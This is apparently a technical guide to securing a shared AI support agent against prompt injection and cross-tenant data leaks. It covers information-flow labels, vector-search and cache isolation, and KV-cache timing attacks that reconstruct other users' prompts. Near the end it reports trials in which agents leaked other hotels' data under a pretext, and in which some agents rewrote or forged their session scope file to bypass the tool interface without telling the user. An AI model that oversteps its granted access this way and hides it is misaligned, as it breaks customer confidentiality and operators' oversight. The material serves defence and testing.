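By this measure, label checks make an agent more useful, because they show which actions are safe without a person's approval. This matters most to a company whose staff would otherwise have to approve every action. But the support agent already pays refunds of up to $200 without approval, so the company would still notice the lost tasks.

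### Labels that spread until everything is untrusted

Labels can only become more restrictive as data moves through a system. If the support agent's planner opens one note that came from a ticket, its whole context becomes untrusted. Any new note it saves is untrusted too, and so is the next run that opens that note. Security researchers call this buildup label creep, and after a few months it may leave little in memory that a refund run could use.

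In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how restrictive labels spread in systems of several agents. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one. With five agents and four sensitive calls in each 20-call task, sending all messages through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with the best arrangement, because an agent picks up the label of any data it passes along.

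This complicates the advice to put agents in separate teams. Fewer links mean fewer routes to check, but labels spread further if data has to pass through intermediaries. The best arrangement in the simulation had a direct link wherever one agent needed another's output, and no other links. Gathering the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped, but no arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation used no language model, so it shows how labels move under fixed rules, not how often the data behind them influenced a result.

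Software can also try to drop labels from data that had no influence. *Sightline* (2026) reports removing half of the unnecessary labels in tests on a small model, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. A reviewer should treat such software like any other detector, because a wrongly dropped label reopens the path.

### Who may lower a label?

Because labels spread, someone eventually has to relax one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, from declassification, which permits a specified release of private data. Whoever can do either can reopen a closed path, so this power should be on the list of components for the removal test.

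In Prudentia, the planner may ask the user to endorse a piece of data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, which the user can endorse once instead of approving each job separately. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but one careless endorsement authorises all ten actions. The researchers left out declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, and they prefer to ask the user about each release.

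Designers disagree about whether a model may decide to allow or deny a flow. *GIF* (2026) tests a language model in that role. The release rule in *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point to evidence, but the model's explanation cannot authorise a release. SafeFlow's rule is safer for refunds and customer records, because a model that can be persuaded to lower a label has the same weakness as any other LLM judge. An injection classifier creates the same problem if the company marks every ticket it passes as trusted, because the injections it misses are then labelled T (trusted).

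*Agent libOS* (2026) limits the damage from a mistaken release by making each release valid only once, for one sender, destination, message and version of the source data. The support agent could treat a staff member's confirmation of an old promise the same way. The confirmation would cover $180 for that firm on that day, and the note would stay untrusted.

### Tasks that must obey the text they read

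Some requests, such as "Pay the bill in this file", can only be carried out if the agent follows untrusted text. Garby and colleagues' agent can endorse such a file, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. With endorsement turned off, the policy blocked the attack but also made the legitimate task impossible.

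The company needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a list of approved payees or a confirmation from the supplier, because no label can distinguish an honest bill from a false one if both arrive in the same file. For the support agent, a refund still has to match the payment records, because a customer's login shows only that she may ask for changes to her own firm's account, not that her claim is true.

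### False answers that change no action

An attacker may only want the agent to tell its user something false. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, including the planted recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because it searched the answer for the other hotel's name. The policy worked as intended, since it allowed public reviews to reach the user.

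Quoting a review does little damage, but a false summary could do more. Costa and colleagues note that an email can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, even though every tool call is correct. A web page could lead the support agent to give customers a wrong refund deadline. The company can require answers about its own rules to come from documents that only its staff can edit, and it can show the source beside any claim from elsewhere. The company still depends on the model's judgement for open questions that need outside sources.

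### Approval and logs

If the company keeps a person at the sink to approve actions, the system can use labels to decide when to ask, as Prudentia does. An attacker can still try to control what the person sees. In an example from Brauchler's talk, the person approves what looks like a friend request while the assistant transfers money. The system should therefore build the approval screen from the actual tool call and show which values came from outside.

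Logs help the company find the route afterwards and recover. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing agents' actions and found few reports of records protected against alteration. It also distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The support agent's log should therefore record both the note that led to the refund and the payment record that justified it. The company can then spot a refund with no justifying record, although the money may already be gone.

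### The dispute over guardrails

Brauchler argues that guardrails (statistical checks such as injection detectors) are not security boundaries. He expects attackers to get past all of them, and says developers can trust a model no more than its least trusted input. A model that reads untrusted data should therefore have no access to sensitive resources. The adaptive attacks that broke most published detectors support his view.

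One argument for trained resistance and detection is that structural defenses prevent agents from doing some work. This argument is strongest for tasks that nobody can plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, because each plan had to allow for whatever might appear on the screen.

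*AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that change as the agent works. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with a defence than without one. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, did best of the five, completing 53.4% of the tasks, compared with about 80% on the AgentDojo benchmark. Its advantage may not come entirely from that training, because it is a different model from GPT-4o.

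Structural checks do not always reduce task completion this much. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent, which compares tool calls with written policies, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports attack success below 1% for two sets of rules, including those of FIDES, when combined with AgentDojo's built-in defence.

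Brauchler accepts guardrails as an extra layer, and a company can train its model to resist injections while also limiting its tools. The remaining disagreement is over whether a low failure rate is enough when a task is too open-ended for structural controls. That depends on how much harm a failure would do and how often an attacker can try. An occasional failure may be acceptable if it gives a customer a misleading answer about opening hours, but not if it emails customer records to an attacker. Refunds and outgoing email follow fixed procedures, so the support agent can use structural controls for those and rely on the model and the classifier when it answers open questions.

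The results for CaMeL and FIDES come from benchmarks. Kolluri and colleagues name OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as products that rely on human confirmation. Parts of the structural approach are in commercial use. Anthropic's hosted agents cannot access their own credentials, and the classifier that approves Claude Code's actions never receives tool outputs. Neither measure tracks labels from source to sink, and it is unclear whether any company runs a label-tracking system for its customers. Costa and colleagues have published code for FIDES, but the software company would have to write and test its own labels and policies.

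### Retesting a repaired path

Repeating the original attack and watching it fail proves little, because the model may simply have resisted it that time. The retest should check the repair itself:

1. Replace the model that reads untrusted text with a test program that returns the most harmful values the interface allows. Brauchler recommends assuming that an attacker controls each model. For the support agent, the program would return every invoice on the list and the largest amount the field accepts.
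2. Choose tasks that legitimately use the dangerous tool. Garby and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 144 banking combinations of task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that the normal plan would never include. Only the other 47 really tested the label checks.
3. Run each attack with the repair switched off and then on, in a copy of the system that holds no real data. An attack that fails both times says nothing about the repair.
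4. Follow the whole delay. Save the setup-fee note in one run, restart the system, restore the memory from a backup, and ask for the money in a later run. The label should survive each step.
5. Test the places where data leaves the tracked system, such as error messages and retries. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer piece of text. They also found that its retry loop ran outside the tracking, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time.
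6. Run ordinary tickets as well, and count the tasks completed and the approvals requested. If the repair blocks too many honest refunds, staff will look for a way around it.
7. Redraw the map with the new components and repeat the removal test on them. A service that assigns labels is a single point of failure for every check that trusts them.

The tester should decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack. For a refund, the attack succeeds if money leaves the account, whatever the agent writes in its reply. The number of test cases also limits what the tester can conclude. Garby and colleagues calculate that even a perfect record on the 47 harder combinations is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%. The test program in the first step gives stronger evidence where the interface allows only a few values, because the tester can try them all.

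## Can one customer's data reach another through memory, search or caches?

The labels that stop the setup-fee fraud record whether an outsider wrote a note, but not which client firm the note concerns. A true note about one firm becomes a leak if the agent reads it while answering another. This can happen without an attacker, because the 200 firms share the support agent's stores. Suppose the company has also added a cache of past answers and tuned the model on old tickets. Six kinds of stored state could then carry data between firms:

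| Stored state | How one firm's data reaches another | Test that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | A note has no owner, or two firms' notes share a key | Save a made-up fact for one firm and ask about it as another | Store an owner with each note and check it on every read |
| Document index | The search ranks passages by meaning and ignores ownership | Search as one firm for a passage that only another firm has | Check ownership inside the search, or give each firm its own index |
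| Answer cache | The second firm to ask a question gets the first firm's answer | Ask the same question as each firm in turn | Reuse answers only within one firm |
| Model server's key-value cache | A faster response reveals that another firm sent the same text | Send one long text as each firm and compare the counts of cached tokens | Separate the cache by firm |
| Traces and logs | One log holds several firms' prompts | Search every log that a firm can open | Log less, and keep a separate log for each firm |
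| Weights tuned on customer data | The model reproduces text from another firm's tickets | Tune a copy on made-up facts and ask for them | Keep private tickets out of a shared model |

### A search returns the nearest text, whoever owns it

The lists of numbers that a retrieval index uses to compare meanings are called embeddings. A vector search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Ownership plays no part in the calculation. Suppose the bookkeeper asks why her firm paid twice, and these are the closest passages in the shared index:

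| Passage | Owner | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Letter disputing a double charge | Another client firm | 0.91 |
| Email about a repeated September invoice | A third client firm | 0.88 |
| Refund rules | Shared by all firms | 0.84 |
| Contract clause on billing errors | The bookkeeper's firm | 0.79 |

If the agent asks for two passages, it gets two strangers' correspondence. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write out the condition that such a search lacks. For a question q from user u, a safe search of the documents D returns only

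{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where θ is the lowest relevance the search accepts and P is the access policy. P has to test the scope of the request as well as the user's entitlement, or the account manager's search could return passages from all 30 of her firms.

### What one forgotten filter exposes

The company can put the ownership check in several places. These designs differ most in what happens when an engineer writes a new search and leaves out the check.

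| Design | With the check in place | If one search omits the check |
|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | No leak, but the filter may discard every result | Text from any of the 200 firms |
| Filter inside the search | No leak, and full results | Text from any of the 200 firms |
| Separate namespaces (named partitions of one database) | No leak, and full results | An error, or text from every firm if the database takes a missing name to mean "search all" |
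| Separate indexes, each with its own credential | No leak, and full results | An error, because the search has no index to open |

In the bookkeeper's case, filtering after the search removes both passages and leaves the agent with nothing, even though the refund rules and her contract ranked next. Fetching extra passages helps only while the index is small. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many as they needed, and the share of relevant passages they recovered fell from 100% in an index of 100 passages to 10% at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. If the support agent fetched 25 passages and each was equally likely to belong to any of the 200 firms, 88% of searches would find nothing from the right firm. An engineer who sees so many empty results may be tempted to loosen the filter.

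Filtering inside the search avoids this problem, and several vector databases support it, but every search has to include the filter. The company can enforce that with a single search service that identifies the firm from the login, adds the filter and holds the only credential for the index, so other code can't search without the filter. The service becomes a single point of failure for all 200 firms' documents, so it needs its own removal test.

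Separate indexes limit the damage from a coding mistake, but the company has to run 200 of them, and namespaces cost less. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* describes a memory service that builds each namespace from the current session's identifiers, while a separate permission policy limits which namespaces an agent's role may open. If the agent constructs the wrong name, the policy denies the request. This would protect the support agent only if each run received a credential limited to one firm, since a single role that serves every firm can open all 200 namespaces.

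### Leakage with the check on and off

In May 2026, Arceo and Narsing reported tests of these ideas in OGX, an open-source framework for running agents. They created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 synthetic documents on partly overlapping topics. They tested four setups, with the ownership check on or off and the loop of model and tool calls running on either the client's machine or the server. They sent each setup 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, and 90 probes containing prompt injections.

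Their main measure is the cross-tenant leakage rate, the share of cross-tenant probes that return at least one passage the user may not see.

| Loop runs on | Ownership check | Leakage rate on 300 ordinary probes | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| Server | Off | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
| Client | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |

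The high rates are unsurprising because the probes asked for other tenants' documents and nothing in the search blocked them. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, an unchecked search leaked on 52% of queries, so the rate depends heavily on the documents and the questions. The injection probes leaked less often than the plain ones, and an attacker doesn't need to trick the model if an ordinary question retrieves the document.

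With the check on, injections had no effect because the search withheld the documents before they reached the model. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. In the test, the check worked equally well on the client and the server, but an attacker can modify the client to call an unchecked search. Running the loop on the server prevents this, though it added about 3 seconds per request.

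Arceo and Narsing tested their own framework. Their guarantee assumes that the login identifies the right tenant and that nobody changes a document's recorded owner. They used a simple stand-in for the login service, so they did not test the first assumption. They also left out timing attacks and anything the model had learned in training.

### Notes with a missing or shared owner

Agents often search their memory by meaning too, so memory can leak the same way a document index can. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a study called MemLeak traced disclosures between users to a pooled memory. In MemLeak's experiments with synthetic users, any one of three fixes blocked the leak: partitioning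 the store, filtering by owner, or checking each note's owner before the model received it.

Memory, search and caches all depend on each note having the right owner, and software that rewrites notes in the background can lose that information. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes such a fault in a memory system. When a user called Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3pm, a background step extracted the appointment as a separate fact but left its owner blank. A blank owner meant "system memory", which everyone could read. The developers found the fault before it exposed any outside user's data, and fixed it with one line that copies the owner from the original note. Their tests include a batch that mixes Alice's notes with Bob's, because a job that assigns owners correctly for one user at a time might still confuse them in a mixed batch.

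A safer default would be to refuse any note with a blank owner and require an explicit label on shared notes. AWS recommends using named namespaces for material that agents share on purpose, such as product knowledge, and setting alarms for when an agent tries to read across namespaces.

Ownership is harder to define for general lessons that an agent learns from its work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group's agent that learns one scientist's crystallography methods and saves them to a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the unpublished research. The support agent could cause a similar leak if a nightly job turned tickets into tips for handling future ones, and a tip about combining two accounts mentioned the merger behind the request.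 The company can restrict each tip to the customer it came from until an employee has removed the private details.

A system can also mix two owners' records if it doesn't check that their IDs are unique. GitHub Advisory Database's *PraisonAI has Memory State Leakage and Path Traversal in MultiAgent Context Handling* (2026) describes this fault in PraisonAI, a framework for running several agents. One component stored each agent's system prompt and conversation history under the agent's ID but did not require IDs to be unique. Agents registered with the same ID shared one record, so an attacker could reuse another agent's ID to read its prompts and history. A second component used the ID in a file path without checking it, which could expose files elsewhere on the machine.

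The advisory rates the severity 6.5 out of 10 and lists version 1.5.115 as the fix. The code it identifies is in an examples file, so a company's risk depends on whether its developers used that code.

Rejecting duplicate IDs, as the advisory recommends, prevents accidental sharing, but a system also has to check that the caller owns the ID it supplies. In *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, a request to change a memory must match both the record's ID and its owner's ID. The software returns the same error whichever ID is wrong, so a caller cannot use it to find out which records exist. The support agent needs the same rule if client firms number their own tickets, because two firms may each have a ticket 1042.

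### Two firms ask nearly the same question

A semantic cache stores past answers and reuses them for similar questions. *Local-Splitter* (2026) describes the mechanism in a tool that reduces the cost of coding agents. The software converts each question into an embedding, and if the cosine similarity to an earlier question exceeds a threshold, it returns the earlier answer without calling the main model. Suppose the company sets the threshold at 0.90:

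1. On Monday, the bookkeeper asks, "Why were we charged twice for September?" The agent looks up her firm's invoices and replies that it took $120 on 3 September and again on 5 September from the account ending 4471, and has refunded the second payment.
2. The cache stores this reply with the embedding of her question.
3. On Tuesday, a clerk at another firm asks, "Why were we billed twice in September?" The similarity between the two questions is 0.96.
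4. The cache sends him Monday's reply.

The clerk now has part of another firm's payment history and wrongly believes that his own firm has received a refund. None of the agent's defences was triggered, because his ticket contained no injection, the model proposed no action, and the agent never queried the customer database, so the access rules there did not apply.

Raising the threshold would not fix this, since two clerks who type exactly the same question produce a similarity of 1. The fault is that the lookup ignores the tenant, which *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) identifies as the core vulnerability in this kind of cache leak. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) gives the corrected rule. For a question with embedding k in namespace u, the cache may return a stored answer i only if

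uᵢ = u and sim(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. The rule also prevents an attacker from planting an answer for users in other namespaces.

The namespace has to match the scope of the request. If it were based on the account manager's user ID, an answer about one of her 30 firms could appear when she opened a ticket from another. If it were based on the firm alone, a junior clerk could see an answer meant for the finance director. The support agent should therefore base the namespace on both the firm on the ticket and the asker's permissions.

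Smaller namespaces produce fewer matches, so the company pays for more model calls and stores more duplicate answers. It can recover some of the savings with a shared cache of answers that staff have written or checked, such as opening hours. Automatically sharing every answer from a run that read no customer records would be unsafe, because the prompt includes the ticket and the model may repeat details from it.

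### What a faster response gives away

While a model reads a prompt, the server computes numbers called keys and values for each token and stores them in a key-value cache. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses those numbers and responds sooner. The faster response can reveal to the second user that somebody already sent that text, even though the second user never receives the first user's copy.

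*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses this signal to reconstruct other users' prompts. An attacker with an ordinary account guesses the next token, and the order in which the server answers shows which guess matches the cache. Counting partial recoveries, the attack on a server running a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model succeeded 99% of the time when the attacker knew the prompt template and wanted the private details, and 95% of the time with no background knowledge. In the hardest of the three prompt collections, it recovered 56 of 180 prompts in full and another 102 in part.

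The attack works only if the cache keeps text for long enough, users can detect when the server reuses it, and they can send many requests with few restrictions. It worked best on a lightly loaded server and weakened with more than 200 simultaneous users. Wu and colleagues did not test public cloud services, where a guess may reach a different machine from the one holding the victim's text.

*From Models to Services* (2026) cites a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers that detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users. Providers now restrict caches to an organisation, workspace or account, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). This restriction does not separate the support agent's tenants, because the software company uses one account for all 200 firms, so the provider sees a single customer.

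Wu and colleagues advised providers to hide cache activity from users, but Sun and Xiao found that disguising the speed of the matching request is not enough. When the cache shortens that request, every request queued behind it also starts sooner, so an attacker can time their own later requests instead. On one server running at up to half its capacity, a single probe was enough to detect whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. The probe was at least 98 percentage points more likely to return "cached" when the text was there than when it was not. Random delays hid most of the signal only when they were around ten times as long as the time saved.

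This second attack can only confirm text the attacker has already guessed. Sun and Xiao did not measure any commercial service. A client firm that can only file tickets may get replies too slowly to measure such small differences. The risk is greater if the company offers live chat or direct access to the model.

Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group that needs isolation. A salt is an extra value that the server includes when it matches prompts, so two firms with different salts never share a cache entry. The software company has to supply the salts because only it knows which requests belong to which firm.

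Separating users' caches slows responses by an amount that depends on how much text the users have in common. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that separation increased the wait for the first token by 2.3–8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3–38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model. In three collections of prompts, the share of cached text that could be reused between users ranged from 9% to 63%. *CachePrune* (2026) describes the effect in stronger terms, stating that separation loses most of the efficiency gained from caching.

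Both papers propose sharing only text that a detector classifies as harmless. Sun and Xiao point out that anything still shared remains detectable, so a private passage that the detector misses is exposed. The support agent has a simpler option because its prompts all start with the same company instructions, which contain no customer data. The harness can insert a different secret random value for each firm right after these instructions. The firms then share the cached instructions, but nothing after them can match across firms, because the server reuses text only if everything before it is identical.

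### Logs, leftover files and tuned weights

Separate models and databases do not isolate customers if their data meets again in a log. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, tested a system that gives each department its own model and vector database and deletes the conversation and its files when a session ends. Their January 2026 results cover both parts of the design:

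| Test | Number of tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a tenant's vector database by guessing or leaking its password | 35 | 2 |
| Look for other tenants' data in the log entries a tenant can see | 20 | 2 |
| Delete files from the user's device despite crashes | 30 | 3 |
| Delete data from the server despite crashes and network faults | 30 | 4 |
| Prevent screen captures, and delete on time when the timer misfires | 12 in total | 50% and 20% |

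The reported defence rate of 92% comes from the first two rows and excludes prompt-based attacks. Zhang and colleagues say that no prompt-based attacks succeeded, but do not report how many they tried. With only 20 log entries, the true share that leaked could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

The other 72 tests have an average success rate of 76.75%. This average weights the four kinds of deletion test equally, so the 12 tests in the last row account for half of it. It also measures data left behind, not data that reached another tenant.

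The user's device sends the server a single request to delete the session, so the data stays if the network drops at that moment. The support agent's server should instead delete expired data on its own schedule and retry until it succeeds. The logging service should record document and invoice IDs rather than whole prompts, and keep each firm's entries separate.

Tuned weights are the hardest of the six stores to repair. A model tuned on one firm's tickets may repeat their contents to another firm, and an ownership check on searches cannot prevent this because the text comes from the model itself. Deleting the tickets later does not remove what the model learned from them. Arceo and Narsing note that a separate model for each tenant would fully isolate their data but would be too expensive at scale. The company can instead tune the shared model on invented tickets and retrieve real ones,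 when needed, through a search that checks ownership.

### The two-tenant canary test

A canary test looks for leaks across all these stores at once. The tester plants unique made-up values in one tenant's data, works as another tenant and looks for the values. For the support agent:

1. Create two test firms, A and B, in a copy of the system with a realistic amount of other data.
2. Plant a different value in each of A's stores, so that a leaked value identifies its source. Use invented facts, such as a supplier called Brackwater that charges $7,316, because a job that summarises notes may drop a random string.
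3. As firm A, check that the agent can find every value. A clean result for B means little if the search cannot find the planted text at all.
4. As firm B, run every workflow that reads stored data. Search in words close to the planted text, repeat A's questions, reopen old tickets, ask for summaries and trigger error messages.
5. Run the background jobs on A's and B's records together, then repeat B's searches.
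6. Repeat the test with many requests from both firms at the same time, and restart servers while they run.
7. Search B's replies, prompts, tool results, memory, cached answers and logs for A's values.
8. Delete A's data and look for the values again.

Some faults appear only under load. If the software keeps the current firm's name in a variable that several requests share, B's request can overwrite the name while the agent is still working for A. This cannot happen when requests run one at a time. Heavy traffic also causes timeouts and moves requests to backup servers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* lists routing and failover errors among the causes of leaks between tenants. The deletion failures that Zhang and colleagues found also involved crashes and lost connections.

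Checking only the replies would miss many leaks. The model may receive A's invoice while answering B and not mention it, but B's next question could bring it out. A's data in B's prompt therefore counts as a failure even if the reply omits it. The choice of measure also matters when comparing results, because Arceo and Narsing's leakage rate counts what the search returned, while Zhang and colleagues use the same name for the share of replies that disclosed something. That share can be zero even when every search leaks.

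The tester should search for the supplier's name and the price separately, since the agent may reword the rest. The key-value cache needs a separate check, because sharing it moves no text between firms and a text search would miss it. The tester can send the same long invented passage as A and then as B, and compare the number of cached tokens the model server reports for each. If B's count is higher than the number of tokens in the company's shared instructions, the two firms are sharing a cache.

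## Can a tool call return another customer's data?

The support agent's database query takes two arguments, a client firm and a month. When the account manager opens a ticket from one of her 30 firms, the model fills in both arguments, and the server checks that she is entitled to see the firm. If a sentence in the ticket leads the model to name another of her firms, the check still passes, because she is entitled to see that firm too. The reply can then contain the second firm's invoices, even though no component has malfunctioned.

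Norm Hardy described this kind of fault in 1988 and called the misled program a confused deputy. One classic remedy is to make the program check whose authority it is using, but a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. Another is to replace the program's broad authority with access only to what the request concerns. Baig and colleagues adapted the second remedy to agents in September 2026.

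### Why a correct check still leaks

Let E(p) be the entitlement of user p. A typical server returns the rows of tenant t if t ∈ E(p), and refuses otherwise. This is safe when an ordinary program makes the request, because the program's code determines t. An attacker who wants a different value has to change the code or steal a credential. In an agent, t is model output, so anything in the prompt can influence it. One successful injection can then reach every tenant in the entitlement:

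Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p)

A tool call made for the bookkeeper can return data from one firm, and a call made for the account manager can return data from 30. If the server checks the support agent's own service credential instead of the user's, either call can return data from all 200 firms.

Baig and colleagues call such an agent a stochastic deputy. It holds more authority than the request needs, may make different choices given the same input, and receives instructions and data through one channel. They therefore treat the model as untrusted and look for a design that stays safe even if an attacker completely controls the model.

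### Five invariants

Their design is for a hotel-management system that several hotels share. Three of the four researchers work for the company that runs it. The agent reaches the system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server publishes a list of tools and the arguments each one accepts. The design has five invariants, meaning properties that must always hold:

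| Invariant | Requirement | On the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | No tool has an argument that selects a tenant | The invoice search takes a month but no firm |
| Context | The scope comes only from a signed token | The server ignores any other claim about who is asking |
| Enforcement | A layer below the tool's code adds the tenant filter | An engineer who writes a new tool cannot leave the filter out |
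| Joins | Every tenant-owned table in a query gets the filter | The filter covers contacts as well as invoices |
| Output | One function masks unneeded personal data in every result | Replies from the database omit dates of birth |

Small mistakes in the code that reads the token can break the second invariant. During development, the hotel system accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary numbers, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel.

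Baig and colleagues allow an exception to the first invariant when a user works with several tenants. A separate tool lists the tenants and lets the agent pick one, and the server checks the choice against the entitlement. This can reopen the original problem, because the model is choosing the tenant again. The support agent avoids this if the account manager chooses the firm in ordinary software before the model starts work.

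### What 373 trials found

Baig and colleagues tested the first invariant by changing only the tool's arguments. Each trial gave an agent a task for a user who was entitled to three hotels but was working in one. The tool server held the only database credential. The trials had three arms:

- **Tenant argument:** the tool took a hotel number, and the server correctly checked it against the user's entitlement.
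- **No tenant argument:** the tool had no field for a hotel, and the server read the current hotel from a session file.
- **Prompt rule:** the tool took a hotel number, and a standing instruction told the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data.

Some trials used blatant injections, either styled as a system command or hidden in a guest's note. Others used a plausible pretext, in which the user said he was preparing a comparison and asked for another hotel's figures. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed that a tool had returned a row from another hotel. The pretext gave these results across eight models:

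| Arm | Trials | Trials with an observed attempt | Trials in which the tool accepted one | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant argument | 41 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| No tenant argument | 56 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Prompt rule | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The server fulfilled all 26 attempts in the first arm because its code allows access to any hotel in the entitlement. The overall leak rate of 63% depends on the mix of models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 leaked in all 18 of its trials, while the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of theirs. Claude had refused all 26 blatant injections in this arm, so a company that tested only for injection resistance would have given it a perfect score.

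Some of the 26 leaks may have been harmless. A manager of three hotels may have a good reason to compare them, and neither the model nor the server could check whether this manager had one. Baig and colleagues regard this as a question of authority, which an injection detector cannot answer.

In the second arm, the tool accepted no requests for another hotel's data because its interface gave callers no way to name a hotel. More trials would not change this result, though they could change a refusal rate. The 24 observed attempts are a minimum, because a well-formed MCP call could not show that the agent had tried to reach another hotel.

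In all 12 leaks, the agent bypassed the tool's interface. The test kept the user's scope in an unprotected file on the same machine where the agent could run commands. The agent changed the file in seven of the leaks and wrote a new one in the other five, and the server then returned the other hotel's data. The agent never told the user. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of its 13 trials, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.4-mini did it in one of 13.

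A company's monitoring could easily miss such changes. Baig and colleagues' first detector looked for a different file location, so it found only the five new files. Some agents also used a session file that belonged to another trial, and the log recorded their actions under that trial. An ordinary audit log likewise records actions under the wrong party when an agent takes someone else's credential.

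Claude did not forge its scope in any of 30 trials, 15 with a command line and 15 without. A command line makes forgery possible, but not every model attempts it. The company cannot control how the next version of the model will behave, but it can control what its agent can write to.

The hotel system uses signed tokens, which an agent cannot forge without the login service's private key. Baig and colleagues tried seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid credential, and the server rejected them all. The test included no valid token, so a server that rejected every request would also have passed.

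The prompt rule's record of 0 leaks in 33 trials is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 of those trials used GPT-5.6, which had declined every pretext without the rule. The evidence that the rule helps therefore comes from Claude, whose leaks fell from 18 of 18 to 0 of 18. That is a large effect, but with only 18 trials, the true leak rate could plausibly be as high as about 18%. Baig and colleagues did not test the rule on Gemini or GPT-5.4-mini, the two models that forged their scope. The company can keep such a rule, which adds almost no expense, but it still needs the other controls.

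### A guarantee for the whole entitlement

The paper's formal goal is that for any sequence of tool calls σ in user p's session,

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p)

The right-hand side is the same set as Reachable(p). The first arm of the experiment therefore also meets this goal, because the server never returned a hotel outside the user's entitlement. The guarantee excludes tenants the user may not see, but it does not prevent confusion between those the user may see, a limit that Baig and colleagues acknowledge. The second arm restricted access further because its session file contained only the hotel in use.

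The software company can close the gap by narrowing the account manager's entitlement. When she opens a ticket, the login service can issue a token for that ticket's firm alone. E(p) then contains only that firm during the run, so the guarantee covers exactly that firm. If she wants to compare three firms, she selects them on screen and receives a token for those three. Her replies to customers should come from a separate run, or the model could put one firm's figures in another firm's email.

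The argument for the guarantee is not a machine-checked proof, and it makes four assumptions:

- All data passes through the filter.
- The login service records the right tenants for each user.
- Nobody changes the scope while a database connection is open.
- A connection that carries one user's scope never serves another user.

### Row rules or one guarded code path

If each tool adds its own filter, an engineer can forget it in any combination of tool and table. With 20 tools and 30 tables, there are up to 600 places to make that mistake, and none of them produces an error message. The company can instead put the filter in the database or in one shared piece of code:

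| | Row rules or restricted views | One guarded code path |
|---|---|---|
| Where the filter is | In the database | In a shared module of the application |
| A new tool omits the filter | The database still applies it | The program stops with an error |
| Other code connects directly with the same account | The database still filters the rows or refuses the query | It can read every tenant's rows |
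| Changes to the database | New rules or views, and restricted accounts | None |

A row rule, which database engineers call row-level security, adds a condition to every query on a table. The databases PostgreSQL and SQL Server support row rules directly. The hotel system uses MySQL, which does not, so Baig and colleagues built restricted views, saved queries that show only the permitted rows. The application's account can read the views but not the tables behind them. The views are slightly weaker than a row rule because the account can change the MySQL variable that holds the scope. Some other databases can make such a variable read-only until the connection closes.

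The guarded code path accepts only queries from a builder that always adds the filter. In an automated inspection of the source code, every tool that used the database went through this builder. But the database account behind it can read every hotel's data, so a maintenance script that opens its own connection with that account can too. In the removal test, both the module and the account would be single points of failure.

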